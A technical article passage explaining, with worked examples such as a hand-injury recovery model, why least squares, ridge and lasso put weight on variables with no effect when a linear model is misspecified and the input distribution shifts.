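# Why least squares, lasso and ridge regression fail when the data distribution shifts and the model is misspecified

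## Linear regression, distribution shift and misspecification

Linear regression predicts a numerical outcome as a weighted sum of numerical inputs. An analyst estimates the weights, or coefficients, from past cases where both the inputs and the outcome are known, then applies them to new cases where only the inputs are known. For example, a hospital might predict length of stay from age, blood pressure and diagnosis. The new cases may come from a different population than the old ones (distribution shift), and the true relation may not be a weighted sum (misspecification). Either problem alone does limited harm, but together they can cause errors that remain however much training data is added.

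### Empirical risk minimisation and three estimators

The usual way to choose a predictor from data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It starts from a class of candidate predictors $h$ and a loss function $\ell$ that measures how bad each prediction error is. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, distinguish the expected error, which is the mean loss over the data distribution $p$, from the empirical error, which is the mean loss over the $n$ observed cases. Computing the expected error requires knowing $p$, so ERM chooses the candidate with the lowest empirical error. If the cases are independent draws from $p$, the empirical error of any fixed predictor is an unbiased estimate of its expected error under $p$, but generally not under a different distribution.

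Ordinary least squares (OLS) is ERM with linear predictors and squared loss:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{OLS}} = \arg\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(y_i - \beta_0 - x_i^\top\beta\right)^2 .$$

Ridge regression and the lasso add a charge for large coefficients to the same objective:

$$\text{ridge:}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \beta_0 - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2, \qquad \text{lasso:}\ \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \beta_0 - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j| .$$

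The analyst sets $\lambda \ge 0$, usually by checking predictions on training cases held back from the fit. Ridge shrinks coefficients towards zero but rarely makes them exactly zero. The lasso sets some of them to exactly zero, so it also selects variables. Both methods are ERM plus a penalty, or equivalently ERM over linear predictors whose coefficients have bounded norm.

With infinite data from a single distribution $P$, OLS settles on its population coefficients. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, write them as

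$$\beta(P) = E[XX^\top]^{-1}E[XY],$$

where $X$ includes a constant 1 for the intercept. The formula makes sense for any $P$ with finite second moments, whether or not the true relation is linear, provided the matrix $E[XX^\top]$ has an inverse. That means no input may be an exact linear combination of the others.

### Two kinds of change in the data

*Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) defines an environment as one joint distribution of inputs and outcome, such as the distribution for one hospital, state or year. Environments can differ in more than one way, and how they differ determines what an analyst can hope to achieve.

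Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, so $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x)$, but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For squared loss, it is enough that the expected outcome $E[Y\mid X=x]$ stays the same. Covariate shift often occurs in sample surveys. Suppose a telephone survey of household spending reaches too many retired people. If a retired couple on a given income spends the same whether or not they answer the phone, the survey misrepresents the mix of households but correctly measures spending for each kind.

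After a steep rise in mortgage rates, the flats on the market may have the same floor areas and be on the same streets as before, yet each sells for less. The inputs are the same, but the distribution of the outcome given the inputs has changed. The literature calls this concept shift, and *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists it separately from covariate shift. The old sales contain no information about the new relation between inputs and price, so no method can recover it from them.

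There is more hope under covariate shift, because the training data already contains the relation to be learned. Xu and colleagues also require the test distribution to have the same support as the training distribution. Combinations of inputs may become much more common or much rarer, but new combinations may not appear.

### Wrong models, stable variables and unstable ones

A model class is misspecified when none of its members equals the true expected outcome given the inputs. For a linear model, this means $E[Y\mid X]$ differs from $X^\top\beta$ for every $\beta$. Buja and colleagues split the outcome into the best linear fit, a "nonlinearity" (the gap between that fit and the true expected outcome) and noise. They also point out that the size of the gap depends on where the inputs lie. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow range, so a linear model can seem correct there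 even if it is badly wrong over a wider range.

A linear model can be wrong because it leaves out a function of variables the analyst has, such as a square or a product, or because the analyst lacks a variable altogether. These cases look alike when written as equations but behave very differently under shift. Sorting the inputs helps show why.

Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, divide them into stable variables $S$ and unstable variables $V$. The outcome depends on $S$, in the same way in every environment. The 2018 paper gives the ears, noses and whiskers of cats as an example, for a classifier of animal pictures. $V$ may go along with $S$, with the outcome or with both, but adds nothing once one has $S$. The ward in which a patient lies may track the severity of the illness closely without affecting recovery,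 and another hospital may assign wards by another rule. Formally, there is one function $f$ such that in every environment

$$E[Y\mid S,V] = E[Y\mid S] = f(S).$$

The assumption allows $V$ to be a consequence of $S$, or a cause of $S$ that affects the outcome only through $S$. But it excludes consequences of the outcome. For example, the treatment that follows a diagnosis helps predict the diagnosis even when the symptoms are fully known, so it cannot be a $V$.

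The analyst does not know which inputs belong to which group, but in principle data from one environment are enough to find out. Xu and colleagues prove that, if every combination of input values has positive density, exactly one smallest set of inputs gives the same expected outcome as the full set. An analyst with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model could identify that set, but a linear model that omits a product term is not flexible enough.

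Kuang and colleagues write the outcome in their 2020 paper as

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + V\beta_V + \varepsilon, \qquad \beta_V = 0,$$

with noise $\varepsilon$ independent of the inputs. The omitted term $g(S)$ is the part of $f$ that the linear model cannot express. (The split is partly a convention, since one can always move a linear piece from $g$ into $S\beta_S$.) A small example has all the ingredients. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be independent fair signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let

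$$Y = 0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2 + S_1S_2 + \varepsilon .$$

In the training environment, a third input $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ with probability 0.9 and $-S_1S_2$ with probability 0.1. The analyst fits a linear model in $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ that omits the product $S_1S_2$, so $g(S) = S_1S_2$. The correct coefficient on $V$ is zero.

Everything needed to predict $Y$ is on file here. Now suppose $S_2$ never made it into the file. Given $S_1$ and $V$, the best guess at $S_2$ in training is $0.8\,S_1V$, and so

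$$E[Y\mid S_1,V] = 0.5\,S_1 + 0.8\,V + 0.24\,S_1V .$$

In an environment where $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ with probability 0.1, the coefficients on $V$ and $S_1V$ change sign. The expected outcome given the recorded inputs has changed, so this is concept shift, though it would have been covariate shift if $S_2$ had been recorded. Even a perfectly flexible model of the training data would predict poorly there. Kuang and colleagues described this failure in 2018, noting that if unrecorded influences on the outcome are correlated with $V$, then $V$ is a useful predictor in one environment but may be misleading in the next. Their 2020 paper excludes this case by assuming that all stable variables are observed, which is a strong assumption for data such as hospital records. Under it, the only source of misspecification is missing functions of observed variables.

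### Why only one combination fails for good

Take a correct linear model first, so that $E[Y\mid X] = X^\top\beta^*$ for some true $\beta^*$. Substituting this into the formula for the population coefficients gives

$$\beta(P) = E[XX^\top]^{-1}E[XX^\top]\,\beta^* = \beta^* .$$

The result does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The true coefficients minimize the expected squared error at every value of $x$, so they also minimize its average over any distribution of $x$. Covariate shift biases the training error as an estimate of the test error, but it does not bias the coefficients.

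The argument holds only if the training inputs vary enough for $E[XX^\top]$ to be invertible. Suppose the analyst corrects the model by adding the product $S_1S_2$. If $V had equalled $S_1S_2$ in every training case, the two columns would be identical, and any split of the weight between them would fit equally well. This problem does not arise when they are equal in only nine cases out of ten. The argument also requires fitting without a penalty, because how much a fixed ridge or lasso penalty shrinks each coefficient depends on how the inputs vary together.

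What covariate shift costs a correct model is precision. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on transfer learning, give the short version: the error in the OLS coefficients shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the squared prediction error in the new environment exceeds the noise by an amount of order $1/n$. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, work out how the shift enters. In their linear example the $d$ training inputs are independent standard normals, and the test inputs have mean vector $\alpha$ and variance $\sigma^2$ each. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, the excess error (the mean squared error beyond the noise that no predictor can remove) is then at most

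$$\frac{\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + \sigma^2 d}{n}$$

once $n$ is large enough. With ten inputs and $\sigma^2 = 1$, moving every mean by one standard deviation doubles this quantity, and moving every mean by three multiplies it by ten. A larger sample makes up the loss. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method using the same training data improves on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their theorem concerns maximum likelihood, which for a linear model with normal noise is the same thing as least squares.

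They suggest that large modern models are expressive enough to make the correct-model case approximately realistic. That is little comfort to someone fitting a dozen coefficients. When the linear model is wrong, no single $\beta$ is best at every $x$. OLS has to trade errors at some inputs against errors at others, and the terms of the trade depend on how often each input occurs. As long as the test inputs follow the training distribution, this is the right compromise, and any weight it puts on $V$ helps. Once the inputs shift, the same coefficients are a compromise for a population that is no longer there, and more training data only pins them down more exactly. (Not every shift does this. If the second moments among the inputs, and between the inputs and the omitted term, stay as they were, so do the best coefficients.)

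| | Test inputs distributed as in training | Test inputs shifted |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear model correct** | OLS converges to the true coefficients; excess error falls like $1/n$ | OLS converges to the same true coefficients; excess error still falls like $1/n$, with a different constant |
| **Linear model wrong** | OLS converges to the best linear approximation for these inputs; excess error levels off at a floor set by the omitted term | OLS converges to the best approximation for the old inputs; excess error can level off well above what a linear model could reach on the new ones |

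### From White to stable learning

Statisticians have known parts of this for a long time. Buja and colleagues trace the study of inference under wrong models to the early 1960s and credit the econometrician Halbert White with developing it systematically. White's *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980) treated OLS as an approximation to an unknown function. According to Buja and colleagues, White already saw that the approximation depends on the distribution of the inputs. He also showed how to compute standard errors that remain valid in large samples when the true function is not linear.

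White studied inference rather than prediction in a new population. Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied prediction in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He found that the unweighted fit is best in large samples if the model is correct, but that if the model is wrong, each training case should be weighted by the ratio of test density to training density. Calculating these weights requires knowledge of the test inputs, and a hospital that sells its model to other hospitals may not know who their patients will be.

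Kun Kuang, Peng Cui, Susan Athey and their co-authors addressed that situation in the 2018 paper, which started a line of work now called stable learning. In causal inference, researchers reweight treated and untreated people until the two groups match on everything else. The 2018 paper adapted this technique and applied it to every input at once, but it handled only binary inputs and outcomes and did not address misspecification. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) and the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues addressed misspecification for linear models. More recent papers include *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025).

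The task in these papers is to learn from one training environment and predict well in a set $\mathcal{E}$ of unknown ones. Kuang and colleagues score a model by its average error and by the standard deviation of its error over the test environments:

$$\text{Average\_Error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\text{Error}_e, \qquad \text{Stability\_Error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\left(\text{Error}_e - \text{Average\_Error}\right)^2}.$$

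For regression, $\text{Error}_e$ is the root mean squared error in environment $e$. Later papers such as *Balance-Subsampled Stable Prediction* (2020) also used Average_Error and Stability_Error. A model with errors of 1, 1, 1 and 3 in four environments has an Average_Error of 1.5 and a Stability_Error of 1. A model with an error of 1.6 in all four has a slightly higher Average_Error but a Stability_Error of 0, and a hospital that might be the fourth environment would probably prefer it. Both scores depend on which environments the experimenter includes. Adding ten environments that resemble the three easy ones lowers the uneven model's Average_Error to about 1.14 and its Stability_Error to about 0.53, although its error in the fourth environment is still 3.

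## How least squares gives weight to a variable that has no effect

A single input is enough to show where the trouble starts. Suppose that $y = x^2$ exactly, without noise, and an analyst fits a straight line. The slope of the best line is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. For $x$ uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, that is

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,x^2)}{\operatorname{var}(x)} = \frac{1/4 - 1/2\cdot 1/3}{1/3 - 1/4} = 1 .$$

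If $x$ is uniform on the interval from 1 to 2, then $x = 1 + u$ with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, and $x^2 = 1 + 2u + u^2$. The best line through $u^2$ has slope 1, as before, so the best line through $x^2$ now has slope $2 + 1 = 3$.

The curve is the same in both cases, and each line is the best one for its own interval. The line for the lower interval is $x - 1/6$, with a mean squared error of $1/180$ there. On the upper interval its error is $241/180$, whereas a line fitted there would again reach $1/180$. In the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) also fits this curve on $[0,1]$, as well as on $[-1,1]$, where the slope is 0, and on $[-1,0]$, where it is $-1$. He warns that such coefficients will differ in a future environment where $x$ has another distribution.

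### When the coefficients depend on the inputs

Buja and colleagues generalize the example in their Proposition 4.1. Among all joint distributions that share the same true mean function $\mu(x) = E[Y\mid X=x]$, the population coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if $\mu$ is nonlinear.

The calculation in the previous section, where $E[XX^\top]$ cancelled, proves the linear half. For the nonlinear half, if half the probability is on $x=0$ and half on $x=1$, the least-squares line passes through the curve $\mu$ at both points. The same is true for any other pair of points. If every pair gave the same line, the curve would be that line. So if $\mu$ is nonlinear, at least two pairs give different lines. With $p$ inputs the argument is the same, but it takes $p+1$ points to determine the fit.

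The proof shows that at least one pair of input distributions gives different coefficients, not that every pair does. For example, when $y = x^2$, least squares fits the same flat line under all input distributions that are symmetric around zero and have the same variance.

The observation goes back to White, but it is easy to miss for anyone who learned regression the usual way. As *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) explains, the standard theory is based on repeating a study with the same input values and new outcomes, so the distribution of the inputs plays no role. This is harmless if the model is correct, but if the model is wrong, its "true" coefficients depend on that distribution.

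As a result, two studies can use the same input variables, outcome and model, reach different coefficients, and both be right. Buja and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the disagreement between studies that meta-analyses report. The sequel, *Models as Approximations — Part II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016), calls a coefficient well specified if it takes the same value for every input distribution that allows one to compute it. The definition also covers methods other than least squares.

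### The weight on V

So far the coefficient that moves belongs to a variable that really does affect the outcome. The more troublesome case is an unstable variable $V$, whose correct coefficient is zero. Take one such variable and any number of stable ones, with

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + \varepsilon ,$$

and let $b_V$ be the population coefficient on $V$ when the analyst fits $Y$ on $S$ and $V$ and leaves out $g(S)$.

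The tool for finding $b_V$ is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Ding proves in its population form. First regress $V$ on $S$, with an intercept, and call the prediction $L(S)$. Let $\tilde V = V - L(S)$ be what is left over, the part of $V$ that $S$ does not linearly predict. According to the theorem, the coefficient on $V$ in the full regression equals the coefficient from regressing $Y$ on $\tilde V$ alone:

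$$b_V = \frac{E[\tilde V\,Y]}{E[\tilde V^2]} .$$

Since $L(S)$ is linear in $S$, any linear predictor in $S$ and $V$ is also a linear predictor in $S$ and $\tilde V$, with the same coefficient on $\tilde V$ as on $V$. Because $\tilde V$ has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $S$, least squares gives it the same coefficient as if it were the only input.

Now substitute the formula for $Y$. The term $S\beta_S$ drops out because $\tilde V$ is uncorrelated with $S$. The noise drops out because it is independent of all the inputs. What remains is

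$$b_V = \frac{E[\tilde V\,g(S)]}{E[\tilde V^2]} .$$

This is the regression of the omitted term on the leftover part of $V$. If the model omits nothing, $g(S) = 0$ and the weight is zero. (It does not matter how one splits $f(S)$ between $S\beta_S$ and $g(S)$, because moving a linear piece from one to the other leaves the numerator unchanged.)

The coefficients on $S$ can go wrong in the same way. Ding also gives a population version of Cochran's formula, which relates a regression with some columns missing to the full one. If $g(S)$ is the missing column, the errors in the coefficients on $S$ and $V$ are the coefficients from regressing $g(S)$ on $S$ and $V$ together. Least squares uses $V$ in the same way as $S$ to approximate the missing column as closely as possible.

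The formula for $b_V$ becomes more useful after one more step. For given $S$, the average of $\tilde V$ is $E[V\mid S] - L(S)$, so

$$E[\tilde V\,g(S)] = E\big[\,(E[V\mid S] - L(S))\;g(S)\,\big] .$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the nonlinear part of the relation between $S$ and $V$. Least squares gives $V$ weight only if the average of $V$ follows a curve as $S$ varies and that curve is correlated with the one missing from the model. If the average of $V$ is a straight-line function of $S$, $V$ receives no weight, however wrong the model is.

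### Why correlation is the wrong test

Even when the model is misspecified, least squares can give zero weight to a variable that has no effect but correlates with one that does. Suppose that $S$ and $V$ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Let the true function be $S^3$, which is far from linear. $V$ is also correlated with this omitted term, since $E[V S^3] = 2.7$, yet the population coefficients are 3 on $S$ and exactly 0 on $V$.

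For jointly Gaussian variables, $E[V\mid S]$ is always linear. Here it is $0.9\,S$, so its nonlinear part is zero and least squares gives $V$ zero weight for every possible $g$. The same result holds for any distribution of $S$, as long as $V$ equals a linear function of $S$ plus independent noise. In a finite sample, the estimated weight on $V$ will not be exactly zero, but it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

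The Gaussian model can still fail in a new environment because the best coefficient on the stable variable $S$ can change. For a cubic function, that coefficient is three times the variance of $S$, so an environment with a wider spread of $S$ needs a larger one.

Conversely, least squares can give $V$ weight even when $V$ is uncorrelated with every stable variable, as in the running example. In the four cases compared below, all variables have mean 0 and variance 1.

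| How $V$ relates to $S$ | Correlation of $V$ with $S$ | Omitted term | Weight on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V = 0.9\,S$ plus independent noise | 0.9 | none | 0 |
| $S$ and $V$ jointly Gaussian | 0.9 | $S^3$ | 0 |
| $S$ Gaussian, $V$ is the sign of $S$ | 0.80 | $S^3$ | −2.20 |
| $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ nine times in ten | 0 with $S_1$, 0 with $S_2$ | $S_1S_2$ | 0.8 |

When $V$ is the sign of $S$, it resembles a common kind of variable in real records, such as a flag that a hospital puts on every patient whose score exceeds some cut-off. The flag is positively correlated with both $S$ and the outcome, but least squares gives it a negative weight. This happens because the step function jumps at zero, where the cube is flat, so the two curves have roughly opposite shapes after their linear parts are removed.

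Kuang and colleagues describe the same mechanism in their 2020 paper, but state the condition too broadly. They give two equations, one for the weight on $V$ and one for the weights on $S$. For a single $S$ with mean zero, a $V$ with mean zero and unlimited data, the equations amount to

$$b_V = \frac{E[V g(S)]}{E[V^2]} - \frac{E[VS]}{E[V^2]}\,(b_S - \beta_S), \qquad b_S - \beta_S = \frac{E[S g(S)]}{E[S^2]} - \frac{E[VS]}{E[S^2]}\,b_V .$$

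From these they conclude that the weight on $V$ is biased if $E[V g(S)]$ or $E[VS]$ differs from zero. But each equation contains the unknown from the other, so one has to solve them together:

$$b_V = \frac{E[V g(S)] - E[VS]\,E[S g(S)]/E[S^2]}{E[V^2] - E[VS]^2/E[S^2]} .$$

With $g = 0$ the numerator is zero for any value of $E[VS]$, so correlation between $V$ and $S$ does not bias the weight on $V$ if the model is correct. In the Gaussian example the numerator is $2.7 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0$, even though both correlations in the paper's condition are large.

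The converse does hold. If $E[V g(S)]$ and $E[VS]$ are both zero, the weight on $V$ is zero too. The proposed remedy, sample weights that remove both correlations, relies only on this converse, so the overstatement doesn't affect it. The overstatement does matter when judging whether an existing model is at risk, because a high correlation between two inputs is poor evidence either way.

### The running example in full

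The running example is easier to follow with a story attached. A hospital wants to predict how long patients with a hand injury will take to recover. Let $S_1$ be the hand the patient writes with and $S_2$ the injured hand, each $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. The product $S_1S_2$ is then $+1$ when the injury is to the writing hand and $-1$ when it is to the other. (For the sake of the arithmetic, there are as many left-handers as right-handers.) As before,

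$$Y = 0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2 + S_1S_2 + \varepsilon ,$$

so what matters most is whether the patient has injured the writing hand.

The variable $V$ records the therapist, $+1$ for Anna and $-1$ for Ben. They are equally good, so the choice of therapist has no effect on recovery. But the hospital sends nine in ten of the writing-hand injuries to Anna and nine in ten of the others to Ben. The analyst fits a linear model to all three columns and does not think to include the product.

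All three inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. They are also uncorrelated. Among right-handers, for example, half have injured the writing hand and half the other, so Anna and Ben see equal numbers of them. The matrix $E[XX^\top]$ is therefore the identity, and each coefficient is simply the average of the input times the outcome:

$$E[S_1Y] = 0.5, \qquad E[S_2Y] = 0.3, \qquad E[VY] = E[V S_1S_2] = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8 .$$

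The fitted model is $0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2 + 0.8\,V$. The coefficients on $S_1$ and $S_2$ happen to be correct, and the entire error is in the weight on $V$.

Apart from the noise, the prediction misses by $S_1S_2 - 0.8\,V$. If $V$ agrees with the product, the squared miss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If $V$ disagrees, it is $1.8^2 = 3.24$. So in a hospital where $V$ agrees with the product in a share $a$ of cases,

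$$\text{excess error} = 0.04\,a + 3.24\,(1-a) = 3.24 - 3.2\,a .$$

A model without $V$ predicts $0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2$ and leaves out the whole product, so its excess error is 1 everywhere. The two models have the same excess error at $a = 0.7$.

| Agreement of $V$ with $S_1S_2$ | Excess error with the weight 0.8 | Without $V$ | With $V$ refitted in that hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (training) | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
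| 70% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 1 | 0.36 |

In the hospital with 10% agreement, Ben treats most of the writing-hand injuries. The therapist column is just as informative there as in the first hospital, and a model fitted to this hospital's data would give it a weight of $-0.8$ and predict equally well. The old model does badly because its weight on the column has the wrong sign for this hospital.

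The usual checks would not reveal the problem. If the noise has variance 1, a training sample of 1,000 patients gives a standard error of about 0.037 on the weight, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.73 to 0.87. White's standard errors, which allow for a wrong model, are the same in large samples. Both kinds of standard error measure how precisely the data determine the coefficient for the training population, where 0.8 is the correct value. Validation on held-out training patients doesn't help either, because the model with $V$ also predicts better for them, with an excess error of 0.36 compared with 1 for the model without it.

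Comparing the inputs of the two hospitals may not reveal the change. Buja and colleagues warn that with several inputs, differences between studies can be almost impossible to diagnose from summaries of one variable at a time. In this example, even summaries of two variables at a time miss the change. Each input is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in both hospitals, and each pair of inputs is independent in both, so the means, variances, correlations and two-way tables are identical. The analyst could see the change only by counting combinations of all three inputs, and with fifty inputs there are 19,600 such triples.

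### How selective sampling creates the association

In the hospital example, the rule for assigning patients makes $V$ correlated with the omitted term. The same correlation can arise without such a rule, through the way cases enter the data.

Suppose that a hospital assigns its patients to Anna and Ben by the toss of a coin, so that $V$ is independent of $S_1$ and $S_2$. Anna happens to be collecting writing-hand injuries for a study, and Ben is collecting the rest. Each of them files nine in ten of the cases they are interested in and one in ten of the others. Among all patients, $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ half of the time. Among the filed cases the share is

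$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9 .$$

An analyst who trains on the files gets the same model as before, with a weight of 0.8 on the therapist. If the hospital then applies the model to all of its patients, the agreement is 50% and the excess error is 1.64, compared with 1 for a model that ignores the therapist. The agreement has not reversed and the hospital has not changed. The model does worse because it is now also applied to patients who are not in the files.

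Whether Anna files a patient depends on $S$ and $V$ but not on the outcome itself, so this is covariate shift. If she had filed only the patients who recovered quickly, the average recovery time in the files would be too short, even among patients with identical inputs.

Kuang and colleagues use selection of this kind to build the environments in their simulations. They generate a large number of cases and keep each one with a probability that depends on how far an unstable variable is from the true function $f(S)$. For one such variable and a positive "bias rate" $r$ greater than 1, the probability is

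$$r^{-5\,|f(S) - V|} .$$

At $r = 1.7$, a case always stays if $V$ equals $f(S)$, and stays with a probability of about 0.07 if the two differ by 1. A negative $r$ reverses the association. Its absolute value is then the base, and the cases kept are those in which $V$ is close to $-f(S)$.

Their simulations start from three designs: $V$ is independent of $S$, $V$ is a linear function of $S$ plus noise, or $S$ is a linear function of $V$ plus noise. All the inputs are Gaussian, so by the argument above the population weight on $V$ is zero in every design before selection, even where $V$ and $S$ are strongly correlated. The weight on $V$ comes entirely from the selection step. Among the selected cases, the average of $V$ for a given $S$ has moved towards $f(S)$, which contains the omitted term, so $V$ now carries some of the curvature that the linear model lacks. Stronger selection ties $V$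 more closely to $f(S)$, and the total error in the OLS weights on five unstable variables rises from 0.24 at $r = 1.5$ to 0.44 at $r = 2$.

### Whether to use V

It would be wrong to call the weight of 0.8 a failure of least squares. In the training hospital it reduces the excess error from 1 to 0.36, and no other linear model in these three inputs does better. If the next patients come from the same hospital under the same rule, ERM is right to use the therapist column as a substitute for the missing product. (The product itself would be better still, and with it in the model the weight on $V$ would fall to zero, but the analyst would have to think of it.)

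Whether $V$ is worth including depends on the hospitals where the model will be used. If the agreement is above 70% in all of them, the model with $V$ is better in each one. Suppose instead that four in five future hospitals work like the training hospital and one in five has the opposite rule. The average agreement is then 74%, and because the excess error is linear in the agreement, its average is $3.24 - 3.2 \times 0.74 = 0.87$. Using $V$ is still slightly better on average than leaving it out, but the excess error is 2.92 in the hospitals with the opposite rule.

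An analyst who knew these proportions could do better than either model. For a general weight $w$ on $V$, the excess error at agreement $a$ is

$$1 - 2w(2a-1) + w^2 .$$

When agreement averages 74%, the best weight is $2 \times 0.74 - 1 = 0.48$, which lowers the average excess error to 0.77. The excess error rises from 0.36 to 0.46 at hospitals with the familiar rule and falls from 2.92 to 2.00 at those with the opposite rule. If the two kinds of hospital are equally common, the best weight is zero.

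Zero is also the best weight for an analyst who knows nothing about the future hospitals and wants to limit the worst case. If the agreement could be anything from 0 to 100%, a weight of $w$ can produce an excess error as high as $(1 + |w|)^2$, which is smallest when $w = 0$. But a weight of zero gives worse predictions at hospitals that resemble the training data. Kuang and colleagues find the same trade-off in their simulations, where OLS predicts better than their own method if the association in the test data resembles the one in training, and much worse if it has reversed.

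## What the lasso and ridge penalties change

A weight below 0.8 on the therapist column would make the running example's model safer at hospitals with a different rule. Ridge regression and the lasso both shrink coefficients, but they penalize every coefficient at the same rate, and how far each one shrinks depends only on how much its variable helps in the training data.

### The running example with a penalty

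The three inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. In large samples the training error of a linear model is therefore a constant plus

$$(\beta_1-0.5)^2 + (\beta_2-0.3)^2 + (\beta_V-0.8)^2 ,$$

and one can minimise each term separately, together with its penalty. Ridge divides all three coefficients by $1+\lambda$, so the weight on $V$ is 1.6 times the weight on $S_1$ at every $\lambda$.

The lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by the same amount, the threshold $t = \lambda/2$, and stops at zero. (Many papers halve the squared error in the objective, which makes the threshold equal to $\lambda$.) As the analyst lowers the threshold from a high value, $V$ enters the model first, at 0.8, followed by $S_1$ at 0.5 and $S_2$ at 0.3. At a threshold of 0.4, $V$ has a weight of 0.4, $S_1$ has a weight of 0.1, and $S_2$ is out of the model even though it affects recovery.

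| Fit | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $V$ | Excess error in training (90% agreement) | Excess error under the opposite rule (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 2.92 |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.89 |
| Lasso, threshold 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 2.05 |
| Lasso, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.91 |
| No inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
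| Least squares without $V$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold between 0.5 and 0.8, the lasso predicts recovery from the therapist alone. Some analysts use the lasso only to select variables and then refit the selected ones by least squares. At a threshold of 0.4, refitting gives $0.5\,S_1 + 0.8\,V$. Its excess error under the opposite rule is 3.01, slightly worse than without the lasso.

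The penalties reduce the error under the opposite rule, but only by pulling all predictions towards the average. Even with an infinite penalty, where the model predicts the same recovery time for everyone, the excess error is 1.34. The model with the correct coefficients on $S_1$ and $S_2$ and a zero coefficient on $V$ has an excess error of 1, but no value of $\lambda$ produces it.

### Why cross-validation does not reveal the problem

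Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn. Like any check on held-out training patients, it estimates the error at the training hospital. With unlimited data, any penalty raises the excess error there above 0.36.

With limited data, a small penalty is worthwhile because it reduces sampling error. For $p$ uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the ridge penalty that minimises the training-distribution error is approximately

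$$\lambda^* = \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the linear model leaves unexplained. In the running example, with a noise variance of 1, this is $1 + 0.36$. For 1,000 patients the best penalty is about 0.004, which lowers the weight on $V$ from 0.8 to 0.797.

More refined tuning methods also select the penalty that works best on new cases from the training distribution. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, compute this penalty for correlated inputs without fitting the model at many candidate values.

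The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of $\lambda$. In large samples, ridge and the lasso depend on the data only through means, variances and covariances. Suppose that at another hospital it makes no difference which hand is injured relative to the writing hand, but Anna's patients really do recover more slowly:

$$Y = 0.5\,S_1 + 0.3\,S_2 + 0.8\,V + \varepsilon ,$$

with a noise variance of 1.36 instead of 1. All variances and covariances are the same as before. Ridge and the lasso give the same coefficients at both hospitals, and cross-validation gives the same error for each $\lambda$. But at this hospital 0.8 is the true effect of the therapist, and shrinking it would be a mistake. No penalty that works from these quantities alone can be right in both cases.

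### Ridge can create unstable weight in a correct model

Least squares gives $V$ no weight in large samples if the linear model is correct, however strongly $V$ correlates with $S$. Ridge doesn't have this property. Take $Y = S$ plus noise, where $S$ and $V$ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, the population coefficients are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.725 \\ 0.225 \end{pmatrix}.$$

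Ridge moves weight from $S$ to $V$ because the squared penalty is larger for one large coefficient than for two smaller ones that add up to it. Moving the weight reduces training accuracy only slightly, since $V$ is nearly a copy of $S$ in the training data.

The amount follows from a general rule, which Timmermans and Alvarez also use. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s$, ridge multiplies the coefficient by $s/(s+\lambda)$. For two inputs with equal variance, the directions are the sum and the difference. Scaled to unit length, the sum of $S$ and $V$ has variance 1.9 and the difference has variance 0.1, so the factors are 0.95 and 0.5. The correct coefficients $(1, 0)$ are half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$. After shrinking, they become

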